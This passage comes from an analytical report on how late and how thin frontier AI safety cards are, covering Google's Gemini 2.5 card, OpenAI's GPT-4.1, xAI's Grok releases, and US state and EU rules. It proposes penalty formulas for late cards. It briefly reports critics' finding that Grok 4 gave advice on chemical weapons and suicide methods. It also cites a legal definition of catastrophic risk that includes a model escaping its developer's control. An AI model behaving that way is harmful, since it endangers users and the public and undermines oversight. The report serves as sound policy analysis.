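The same wide search may help explain why xAI scored only 14 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index in the same year, although the index was also based on an older model, Grok 3, and covered many other subjects. Whether xAI ranks near the top or the bottom depends mainly on which model and subjects the rater picks.

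Running the Atlas every day could measure lag cheaply. Scoring 50 models costs less than $3, so daily runs would cost about $1,100 a year. The rater could see which day a model's safety score jumped and count the days since its release. Mamirov and colleagues plan to track documentation across versions, but their published scores cover only one point in time.

### Completeness and rigour

A full card can still describe a poor test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe their tool, which collects published test results and shows readers what information is missing around each score. One of its signals is completeness, the share of 28 fields that are filled in for a benchmark, which they warn measures "adequacy not rigor". The tool shows only the gaps and gives no letter grades, pass marks or rankings.

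A company can document a test properly and still leave readers with the wrong impression, as OpenAI's virology testing of o3 shows. OpenAI disclosed that it had used a version with one correct answer per question, and reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, where they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling. The recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

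Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had 10.7% of its fields filled. That figure probably makes reporting look worse than it is, because 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching descriptive record in the database, and the median benchmark is likely one of those without. Their comparison of developers' and outsiders' reporting is more relevant to model cards. When a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the test and the developers had filled in none.

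Reuel and colleagues don't measure timing either, but their tool records whether a score came from the developer or from someone else. A model with no card might therefore show up as one that only outsiders had tested.

### Google's six pages

Google's April 2025 card drew the most detailed complaints about thinness. Kahn and Nolan quote Kevin Bankston, who called the card part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reports similar criticism from two founders of AI policy groups, Peter Wildeford (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) and Thomas Woodside (Secure AI Project). Wildeford said the card had too little information for anyone to verify Google's safety commitments. Woodside pointed out that Google had last published dangerous-capability test results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

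According to Gülen, the critics also objected that the card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks. But at least one early copy, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, lists evaluations under the framework among the tests Google ran. It gives no results from them, so the critics' objection was still largely justified.

The rest of the card gives more detail on capabilities than on safety. Google gives Gemini's scores on 12 capability benchmarks and compares them with those of five rival models. For safety it gives five automated results, all as changes from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of its text safety policies, for example, fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google does not give the old rate, so the new one could be 1.4% if the old rate was 5%, or 26.4% if it was 30%. It says only that its separate pre-release checks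 showed "low violation rates", and it mentions human red teaming without giving any findings.

Google's main defence was that a fuller technical report would follow. It also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", in the first paragraph of the April card. The 9 May update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) dropped the promise about dangerous capabilities from that paragraph but kept the one about the technical report.

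A defender of the card could also argue, with good evidence, that page counts are a poor measure. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that a developer could meet many of them in a few sentences. Their reporting template is three pages long. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 ran to 122 pages and OpenAI's on o3 to about 32, yet each met 11 criteria for its best-reported benchmark. Some of Anthropic's extra pages cover things that STREAM leaves out, such as its bioweapon-planning trial, but the reports still differ far more in length than in score. Page counts can also be inconsistent. Kahn and Nolan counted six pages in Google's card, while the copy dated 16 April has seven numbered pages, the last nearly empty.

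This argument doesn't justify Google's card, because critics were mainly asking for missing results, and Google could have answered much of the criticism with one more page. xAI's eight-page Grok 4.20 card includes scores for virology, hacking and deception.

Google's card also shows how a completeness score can be too high for a thin card. The card covers inputs, outputs, training data, hardware, software, sustainability and intended uses, though some of them vaguely. In the Atlas, the five sections outside safety and risk make up 51% of the total score, so a developer could get more than half the points without publishing any safety results.

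### When a thin card amounts to an omission

A card can be thin on one risk and effectively missing on another, so a rater should judge each risk separately. A useful test is to ask what a reader would not know about a risk if the card did not exist.

| What the card contains on a given risk | Classification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Omission in substance | DeepSeek's 22-page R1 report, on severe risks |
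| Names of tests but no results | Omission in substance | Google's April 2025 card, on dangerous capabilities |
| Results only for another version of the model | Omission in substance, unless the company estimates the difference | A variant covered only by a report on its model family |
| Results with no usable point of comparison | Thin | Google's April 2025 card, on violations of its content policies |
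| Results with a human baseline and a conclusion about risk | Not thin on this point | xAI's Grok 4.20 card, on virology |

The exception for other versions follows STREAM, which gives a company full credit for testing an earlier version if the company estimates how much the released model differs in capability. Without that estimate, a reader can't know whether the results still apply.

By this test, Google's April card is thin on harmful content and an omission on dangerous capabilities. It gave readers five changes in automated scores for harmful content. On weapons and cyberattacks, it told them only that Google had done some testing, which a spokesperson had told Fortune before the card came out. SemiAnalysis's rule for Chinese developers would still count the card as a disclosure, because a change in the rate of harmful output is a number about a named model.

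The classification also changes the measured lag. Google's card was 22 days late, but if Google first published dangerous-capability results for the model in the late-June documents, those results were about 94 days late.

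## Legal deadlines for publishing safety documentation

The White House and Seoul commitments set no deadline for publication, but newer laws do. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish certain safety information by the day they release a new frontier model, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. The EU also sets a deadline, but it requires developers to send the full report to a regulator.

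### Which models California's law covers

California's governor approved SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. In the statute, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a model's status depends on how much computing went into it. How well it performs against rival models doesn't matter. A frontier model meets two conditions:

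- It is a foundation model, meaning that its developer trained it on a broad data set, designed it for general output and can adapt it to a wide range of tasks.
- Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to turn it into a product, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The law covers the product, although neither stage alone would have exceeded the threshold.

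SB 53 could not have applied to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a card in April 2025. If OpenAI released the same model today, its argument that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" would not exempt it. The model would meet most of the legal test, because it is plainly a foundation model, OpenAI presented it as new, and customers could use it from the first day. But OpenAI would owe a report on launch day only if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how capable the model was. OpenAI has not disclosed how many operations the training took.

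Developers can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The definition does not mention the computing used for the larger model, so the smaller one might stay under the threshold while gaining much of the larger one's ability.

The legislature seems to have anticipated that outsiders would struggle to check the number. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. One factor it must consider is whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

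SB 53 also applies to "a substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model, which matters for companies that release a new variant every few weeks. The statute does not define the phrase. Large developers partly set the test themselves, because each must explain, in the safety framework the law also requires, how it decides that a change is big enough to need a new report.

### When the report is due and what it contains

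A frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" on its website "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The only exception is access given mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate the model.

This definition largely settles when the clock starts. Google's "experimental" label on Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have delayed the deadline, because anyone could use the model from 25 March 2025. A limited preview for paying customers would normally start the clock too, since the law does not require general access. A developer could still argue that a preview was mainly for evaluation, which would be reasonable for a handful of invited testers but very weak for a free public release.

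The report's required contents depend on the developer's size. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Every frontier developer must state | A large frontier developer must also summarise |
|---|---|
| Its website | Its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model |
| A way for people to contact it | The results of those assessments |
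| The model's release date | How far outside evaluators were involved |
| Supported languages | Other steps it took to follow its own framework |
| Types of output | |
| Intended uses | |
| General restrictions on use | |

A smaller developer can meet its whole duty with a short web page and no safety results. A large developer must do more, but its obligations are still narrow because of how "catastrophic risk" is defined. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Bias, hallucinations and most harm to individual users fall outside the definition.

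A company could comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about fairness or societal risks, so the law is unlikely to be the regulation that releases companies from the White House commitments.

The statute deems a developer compliant if it puts the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", but it doesn't require a card. A company could therefore publish a one-page transparency report on launch day and the full card 30 days later without breaking the law. A scorer who measures lag to the first card would record 30 days, while the legal lag would be zero.

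Conversely, an early card may lack something the law requires. Google's April 2025 card gave no results from dangerous-capability tests, so it would have fallen short on the second item in the right-hand column if SB 53 had applied. xAI's Grok 4.20 card is weakest on the third item because it barely describes the role of its outside evaluators, but the law's phrase "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" could be read strictly or leniently.

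GPT-4.1 also shows the limits of the content rules, which require a developer to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework. If OpenAI's framework did not call for a new assessment of a model weaker than o3, a compliant report, published on time, might have contained little more than a statement to that effect.

### Redactions and penalties in California

SB 53 lets developers remove information from a published report when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This helps anyone grading a thin card, because a developer that withholds a required result should say so in the report. In a voluntary card, readers cannot tell whether a missing biology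 result was withheld as a precaution or the test was never run.

A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to report a serious safety incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

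SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish the seven basic items on time, but its penalty section does not cover them, so the law sets no fine if they miss the deadline.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the lowest figure at which the penalty can apply, takes in that much in under 18 hours. For a late report, the publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

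The statute has no grace period and no provision for curing a violation, so a report published six days after deployment breaks the deadline just as a missing one does. Because the penalty depends on severity, a court could treat the short delay more leniently, but the legislature did not explain how to measure severity or specify whether each further day without a report is a new violation. The phrase "fails to publish ... a compliant document" reads more naturally as one violation per report.

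### The EU's deadline for the regulator

The EU's deadline for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). This is one chapter of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with their binding duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A company that signs it promises to send the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market.

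Signatories may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith and they send an interim report without delay. In the interim report, they must justify their conclusion that the risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how they decided to go ahead. They must also report anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient way of training.

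The interim report can omit test results, descriptions of safeguards and any reports from outside evaluators. For about three weeks, the regulator may therefore have the company's reasons for considering the model safe but not the evidence. The public had less than this during the delay over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fifteen business days from 25 March 2025 would have ended on 15 April, one day before Google published its card. The comparison is only illustrative, because the Commission published the code that July and the extension applies to a private report.

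The full Model Report is much more detailed than a typical card. The company must include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks
- how it ran and scored each test, and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities
- comparisons with human performance where they apply
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation

None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored included an example question. Signatories may redact the regulator's copy only where national security law requires it.

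Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information from it, and they need not publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer than an existing reference model. The code sets no separate deadline for the public summary. Under the code's transparency chapter, companies provide technical documentation to the AI Office on request and are only encouraged to release it publicly, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A company could therefore meet every EU deadline and still receive the lowest mark from a rater who relies on public documents.

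The code handles updates better than most voluntary cards do. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety justification, it must finish the updated report before releasing the change. It must send any confirmed update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog, a version number and a date. For its most capable models, it must provide a new version at least every six months, with some exceptions. Google's April and June 2025 cards would have been easier to compare if the public versions had followed these rules.

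The EU also defines the covered models differently. According to the statement by the chairs who led the drafting, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. But the chairs argue that the definition mainly depends on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and they asked the Commission for a quick way to contest the presumption. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was behind the frontier could therefore matter in Europe, though it would be irrelevant in California.

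The EU deadline is counted from a model's release in the EU, which can be later than its US release. A Model Report for Grok 4.5 delivered on 14 July 2026, six days after the model's first release outside the EU, would have been on time. The public card has the same date, but it does not show whether the AI Office received a Model Report.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 bring the act into line with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027.

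The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's threshold, definition of deployment, list of contents, system-card rule and redaction rules nearly word for word. As in California, the report is due before or at deployment, and only large developers can be penalized. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Private individuals cannot sue under it.

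Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the act's start date, with some duties phased in a year later. The penalties match New York's, and large developers must provide their safety summaries in a machine-readable format. That format could make it much easier to track reports automatically, which the AI Transparency Atlas tries to do by searching the web.

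The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires safety frameworks and annual audits from 2028. It sets no later date for transparency reports, so the duty to publish them at release should begin when the law takes effect in January 2027. However, the assessments that large developers must summarise are those conducted under the safety framework, which Illinois does not require until 2028. This gap should matter little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

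From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied and explain any material deviation. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A late transparency report could therefore appear in a public audit even if the Attorney General never goes to court. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

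| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Published July 2025, voluntary |
| Report due | By deployment | By deployment | By deployment | By placement on the EU market |
| Permitted delay | None | None | None | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report |
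| Recipient | Public | Public | Public | AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
| Maximum penalty for a missed report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the code itself |

The state laws apply cumulatively, so from 2027 a large developer that released a frontier model in all three states without a report could owe up to $3 million for the first such release and up to $7 million for each later one.

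### Enforcement and the 2026 Grok releases

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force when xAI released Grok 4.20, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, so New York and Illinois could not have penalised xAI for a late report on any of these models. As of early October 2026, it is unclear whether California's Attorney General has acted on a missing or late report from xAI or anyone else. A penalty would require a civil action, which would normally be public, but the office could be investigating without announcing it.

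The published dates would support a case on Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5, whose cards were late, but not on Grok 4.6. To win a case, the Attorney General would still have to show several things that the dates don't settle:

- The model's training took more than 10²⁶ operations. This seems likely for the flagship of a company with xAI's resources, but it needs evidence.
- The release was a new model or a substantially modified version of an older one. xAI could hardly deny this for Grok 4.5, which it launched under a new number. It might argue about Grok 4.20.
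- xAI had not already published the required information elsewhere on its website. The Grok 4.5 announcement contained no safety results, but a separate page could have satisfied the law.

xAI should meet the law's revenue test, because the test includes affiliates and xAI belongs to SpaceX. The law also requires a developer to publish "clearly and conspicuously", and SpaceXAI's announcement of Grok 4.6 did not name the model's card. A card that is online on launch day might still fail that requirement if readers can't find it.

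Employees may be the best source for the missing facts because they are more likely than outsiders to know how much computing power a model took. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing the risk of serious safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that they have reasonable cause to believe their employer broke the law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about these disclosures, but the report need not identify the companies or models.

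In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The complaint concerned the law's ban on developers breaking their own frameworks, not the timing of the system card. OpenAI disputed the accusation, arguing that its framework required the safeguards only for a model that combined strong hacking ability with the capacity to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that capacity.

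An outside group can make this kind of complaint by comparing two documents the company published, but it cannot itself sue the company. The company can answer with its own reading of a framework it wrote. An allegation of lateness leaves less room for interpretation. The accuser needs the dates of deployment and of the report, and the developer's best answers are that the model falls below the computing threshold or that it had published the information elsewhere.

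The new deadlines have had little direct effect on ratings so far. The AI Safety Index gives reviewers these laws as context, not as thresholds for grades. A reviewer may consider missing California's deadline serious and lower a company's grade for it, but no rule requires this. A company could also comply with every law described here and get a poor grade, because the laws require much less in a report than reviewers expect from a good card.

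## Setting the penalty: lateness, cure and a worked comparison

California's legislature could set by law when a report is due and the penalty for a missing one. People who compile ratings have to justify the same choices, and companies have already argued against them. Google said that a preview was too early for a card, OpenAI said that a model behind the frontier did not need one, and xAI's safety adviser answered critics by saying that the company had run its tests. A scorer who accepts one of these arguments has no lapse to penalise in that case, so scorers have to judge the arguments before deciding how many points to deduct.

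### Previews and the start of the clock

Google had a real argument for waiting. TIME reports that in April 2025 Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said Google releases experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, improves them, and then publishes the card at the production launch. A card for the experimental version would describe a model that Google meant to replace.

Safety documents sometimes stop matching the models they describe. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine used dated or versioned names, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in the safety document. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it with newer ones. One person scored the companies, using only public material,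 though a co-author audited the evidence.

However, the remedy for a changing model is to publish a dated card and update it, as Google did that spring when it revised its first card after 12 days. Doshi also said that Google had already run its safety tests, so the company was not waiting for results. The release was not limited either. Days before she spoke, Google had opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, because it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

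Counting from general availability also lets the company decide whether the count ever starts. By Google's reasoning, it never owed a card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model stayed experimental. Exempting experimental models makes sense when a trial has only a few invited users, because the developer can warn them directly. A scorer can therefore start counting on the first day that people outside a chosen group of testers can use the model, which is close to California's definition of deployment.

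It is harder to decide when the clock should start for a model first released as an anonymous preview. Willison, a software developer who writes a weblog on AI, reports that GPT-4.1 spent the two weeks before its launch under the codename Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Counting from first public access would start its clock around the beginning of April instead of on 14 April. But publishing a card then would have revealed whose model it was and ruined a blind trial. The named launch is probably the better starting point, because people who try an anonymous model know that nobody vouches for it, whereas people who opened Gemini 2.5 Pro had Google's name and claims to go on.

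### Models behind the frontier

An OpenAI spokesperson defended the decision on GPT-4.1 by citing two company documents, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. The first, the Preparedness Framework, is OpenAI's policy on severe risks. It focuses on deployments that have "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks aren't addressed by an existing safeguards report. The second, a 2023 post, gives priority in safety testing only to models beyond the industry frontier.

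The reasoning is sound but limited. If a company has tested its strongest model and found that it gives no real help with a bioweapon, a weaker model probably gives none either. Repeating every test would take time that safety staff need for the next flagship. SemiAnalysis's 857 Chinese releases give an idea of how many full cards a rule without exemptions would require.

For GPT-4.1, though, the stronger model was o3, and OpenAI published o3's card two days after it released GPT-4.1. For those two days, the exemption relied on results that nobody outside the company could read. The reasoning also applies only to severe risks, where a model has to be capable to be dangerous. It does not cover whether a model follows its instructions. SplxAI, a company that sells adversarial testing, tested this by building a financial-adviser chatbot with 11 security directives and running more than 1,000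 simulated test cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Adding OpenAI's prompting advice to the existing instructions did not help. Writing new instructions from scratch did, but it took the researchers four to five hours.

SplxAI profits from finding faults. It tested one kind of chatbot and no severe risks, so its result does not contradict OpenAI's claim about severe risks. It does show that whether a model is behind the frontier is a poor guide to its risk of everyday misuse. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the SplxAI researchers, accepted that OpenAI's position was consistent but thought it made little sense for a model that OpenAI advertised as a successor to GPT-4o. OpenAI told customers at launch that human graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. Businesses that upgraded because of that claim had no safety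 results for the new model.

A year later, on 5 March 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Thinking with a card and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro without one. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) pointed out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that Pro beat the best models from Google and Anthropic on several benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it scored 83.3% against 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. After readers objected, Mahajan and the co-author added that Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra machinery that makes several attempts and picks the best.

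On that view, safety tests of the underlying model should be enough, because anyone could build a similar system around it. But OpenAI tested GPT-5 Pro separately on biology, explaining that parallel attempts can raise scores. If that is true of dangerous tasks, a card for the plain model understates what a paying customer can get.

A workable rule would cover every model or mode that a customer can select by name, and let the developer comply with little extra work where another card already covers the same ground. For GPT-4.1, a page that referred to o3 for severe risks and gave fresh results on refusals and jailbreaks would have been enough. Pro would need an estimate of how much the extra attempts add. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025) proposes something similar for the largest developers. The accompanying framework calls for a card when a company deploys a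 new model or adds "a substantial and new capability" to an old one. GPT-4.1 is plainly a new model, but it is arguable whether Pro has a new capability or only more of an old one. Anthropic usually publishes its cards at launch, so the rule would require little change from it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that people could disagree about whether companies need to test fine-tuned models, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off an earlier commitment. That suggests a company should at least have to publish any exemption before the release it excuses.

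### Testing without publishing

Dan Hendrycks relied on a reasonable distinction between testing a model and publishing the results when he replied to xAI's critics that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Tests can lead a company to add safeguards even if outsiders never see the results. Detailed results on biology might also help the wrong people, and the Seoul text lets companies withhold information for that reason. Even Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic who called xAI's conduct "reckless", treated the testing itself as important. According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, he wrote that Google and OpenAI had issues of their own but at least did something to assess safety before deployment and documented what they found.

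Nobody could check Hendrycks's claim. Marks wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards, according to Nolan. xAI answered the question about safeguards in a card it published six weeks after the launch, where it named biology as its area of highest concern. On the virology troubleshooting test, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% in the web version, against 22.1% for human experts. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, it scored 47% and 44%, against 38.4%. Because of these results, xAI put filters against biological and chemical weapons requests on all its products.

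So the results did call for extra safeguards, and users and outside researchers had no way of knowing this for 42 days. It is also unclear from the August card which safeguards were in place at launch. In July, the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak had complained that Grok offered advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and an anonymous tester on the LessWrong forum had found "no meaningful safety guardrails". In August, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in its test set. Either xAI strengthened the model in between or its tests missed the problems the critics had found.

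xAI removed this ambiguity in its next card. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company states that it evaluated the model before release, on a "near-final release checkpoint", meaning a version saved shortly before the final one. One sentence of this kind lets a scorer separate a company that tested late from a company that only published late.

A private claim can also be true and still give the wrong impression. For example, Google DeepMind assured the parliamentarians that the UK AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5, but it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the release on 25 March. It also named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, which the card had left out.

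A bare statement that tests took place should therefore earn no credit on a rating item about cards. It could earn credit on a separate item about testing if an independent body confirmed which tests the company ran and when. If the two items were combined, a company with good tests and no card could score the same as one with a good card and poor tests.

### What later publication repairs

Once a scorer has decided that a model needed a card and that the card was late, the simplest choice is a full cure, which treats any card published by the evidence cut-off as if it had been on time. A single snapshot at the cut-off has this effect. It takes little work and avoids arguments about dates, but it doesn't penalise delay before the cut-off. The last two cut-offs of the AI Safety Index, on 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026, were 207 days apart. A company could have released a model on 9 November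 and published its card in the last week of May without any effect on its grade, while a rival that released a model on 27 May would have had only seven days to publish its card.

A permanent mark for missing launch day has the opposite fault. It gives a company a strong reason to publish on time, but after that the penalty is the same whether the company publishes a week late or never. A card can also embarrass its publisher or help a plaintiff, so a company that has missed launch day may prefer not to publish at all. Under a permanent mark, ratings would have given xAI no reason to disclose in August that Grok 4 outperformed experts in virology.

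The choice between these rules depends on whom a late card helps. A business that built a service on Grok 4 in July 2025 decided without knowing about the biology results or the state of the filters, and the August card came too late to change that decision. The card did help a customer who signed up in September, a researcher comparing Grok 4 with its successor, and the July business when it considered whether to keep using the model. Part of the penalty should therefore be permanent, because the harm to early users is, but the rest should be removed when the card appears, because later readers benefit from it.

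The penalty should therefore rise with each day of delay, stop rising when the company publishes, and stay below the penalty for omission. The company then still has a reason to publish sooner, even after it misses the deadline.

### Grace periods and hurried cards

Scorers also have to choose between counting lateness from the first day and allowing a grace period. Anthropic's proposal and the American state laws allow none. The main objection to having no grace period is that staff would write the card in the rush before a launch. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes given safety teams only hours or days with their results before deployment, which they regard as a sign of a "hurried approach to risk management". A strict deadline could make this worse. If the penalty for missing launch day is large and the standard for content is low, the easiest response is to publish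 two vague pages on time.

A one-month grace period would ease the pressure but leave early users uninformed, and a month is long compared with how quickly newer models replace or overtake older ones. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 only 35 days after Grok 4.5. Mahajan and the co-author estimate that GPT-5.2 Pro led on some biology tasks for 56 days, from its release on 11 December 2025 until Claude Opus 4.6 arrived on 5 February 2026. A card published at the end of such a period is mostly useful as a historical record.

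The company can also relieve the pressure by postponing the launch, though competition makes that hard. Splitting the duty would be easier. On launch day, the company would publish a short notice listing the tests it ran, the version it tested and its conclusion about severe risks. The full card could follow, with a penalty that grows each day until it is published. A company that has finished its tests can write the notice in an afternoon, so failure to publish one would itself be informative. The interim report in the EU's code works similarly but goes to the regulator.

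### Late accounts and late trial results

Under a long-established rule, Companies House, the UK's company register, automatically fines companies that file their annual accounts late. Its *Late filing penalties* sets out the bands. The table adds the late cards that would fall in each band, counting lateness from first public access.

| Delay | Private company | Public company | Late cards in this band |
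|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | £150 | £750 | Grok 4.5 (6 days), Gemini 2.5 Pro (22), Deep Research (23) |
| 1 to 3 months | £375 | £1,500 | Grok 4 (42), Grok 4.20 (at least 49) |
| 3 to 6 months | £750 | £3,000 | None |
| Over 6 months | £1,500 | £7,500 | None |

A company that files three weeks late still pays its £150, so filing does not cure the lateness, but it does stop the penalty from growing. A company that never files faces worse consequences, since it risks a fine and removal from the register under *Penalties for late filing*, the government's guidance for private companies. A rating needs the same order, with the lightest treatment for cards published on time, a heavier penalty for late ones and the heaviest for missing ones.

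Two of the register's rules are worth borrowing. Accounts count as delivered only when they arrive in the correct format, so a company can't meet the deadline with a blank form. A rater could likewise refuse to count a card below some minimum of content. The register also doubles the penalty for a company that is late two years in a row. xAI was late with the card for Grok 4.20 and then with the card for Grok 4.5, so under this rule its penalty for Grok 4.5 would double, even though that card was only six days late.

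The analogy is weaker on urgency. The register charges private companies only a tenth of the maximum fine in the first month of lateness, which suits accounts because they describe a year that has already ended. People start relying on a model the day it comes out, so the early days of a delay should carry a larger share of the maximum penalty.

Clinical trials offer evidence on whether deadlines work. In the United States, researchers have 12 months from a trial's primary completion date, when they collect the final data for its main outcome, to post results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. In 2016, regulators gained the power to fine those who don't, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. Most trials by British universities fall outside this law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*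 found that, in October 2020, 1,468 of the universities' trials were overdue by the registry's 395-day standard and had no results there. Only four of these were legally required to post results. Universities that did post results took an average of 981 days from completion. Good practice alone evidently did not get the results posted, and the voluntary commitments on model cards are in roughly the same position.

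Legal duties seem to help even when fines are rare. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found results on the registry for 46% of trials in its sample, compared with 77% in earlier research on trials under a legal or funding mandate. The study attributes the difference to the mandates, although regulators had barely used financial penalties. The two groups differ in other ways, so the mandates may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison gives some reason to think that a published, dated criterion would change behaviour even if each point were worth little.

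Medical journals apply a no-cure rule to trial registration. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains that since 2005, members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first participant if they want to publish in those journals. Registering late does not repair the lapse, because registration is meant to record the plan before the researchers see any data. The rule is harsh, but registering takes little effort and researchers know the deadline in advance. These two conditions support splitting the duty for model cards, with no cure for a missing launch-day notice, which is easy to write, and partial cure for a late full card, which takes more work.

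### A worked comparison

The following formula is the author's illustration, and no rating uses it. A missing card costs 1. Any other card costs

penalty = 0.5 × min(lag/60, 1) + 0.5 × (1 − *c*)

where lag is in days and counts as zero if the card came before the clock started. The letter *c* is completeness, from 0 for an empty card to 1 for a full one, and a tool such as STREAM or the AI Transparency Atlas could supply it. Lateness can cost up to half a point, and so can thinness. Sixty days is roughly how long GPT-5.2 Pro stayed ahead on the tasks mentioned above. An empty card that arrives after day 60 costs 1, the same as no card.

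This example assumes *c* = 0.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's first card, which had some results on harmful content but none on dangerous capabilities. Thinness adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to the penalty. If lateness is measured from 25 March, the card was 22 days late, which adds 0.5 × 22/60 = 0.18, for a total of 0.48. If it is measured from general availability in June, the card was early and the total is 0.30.

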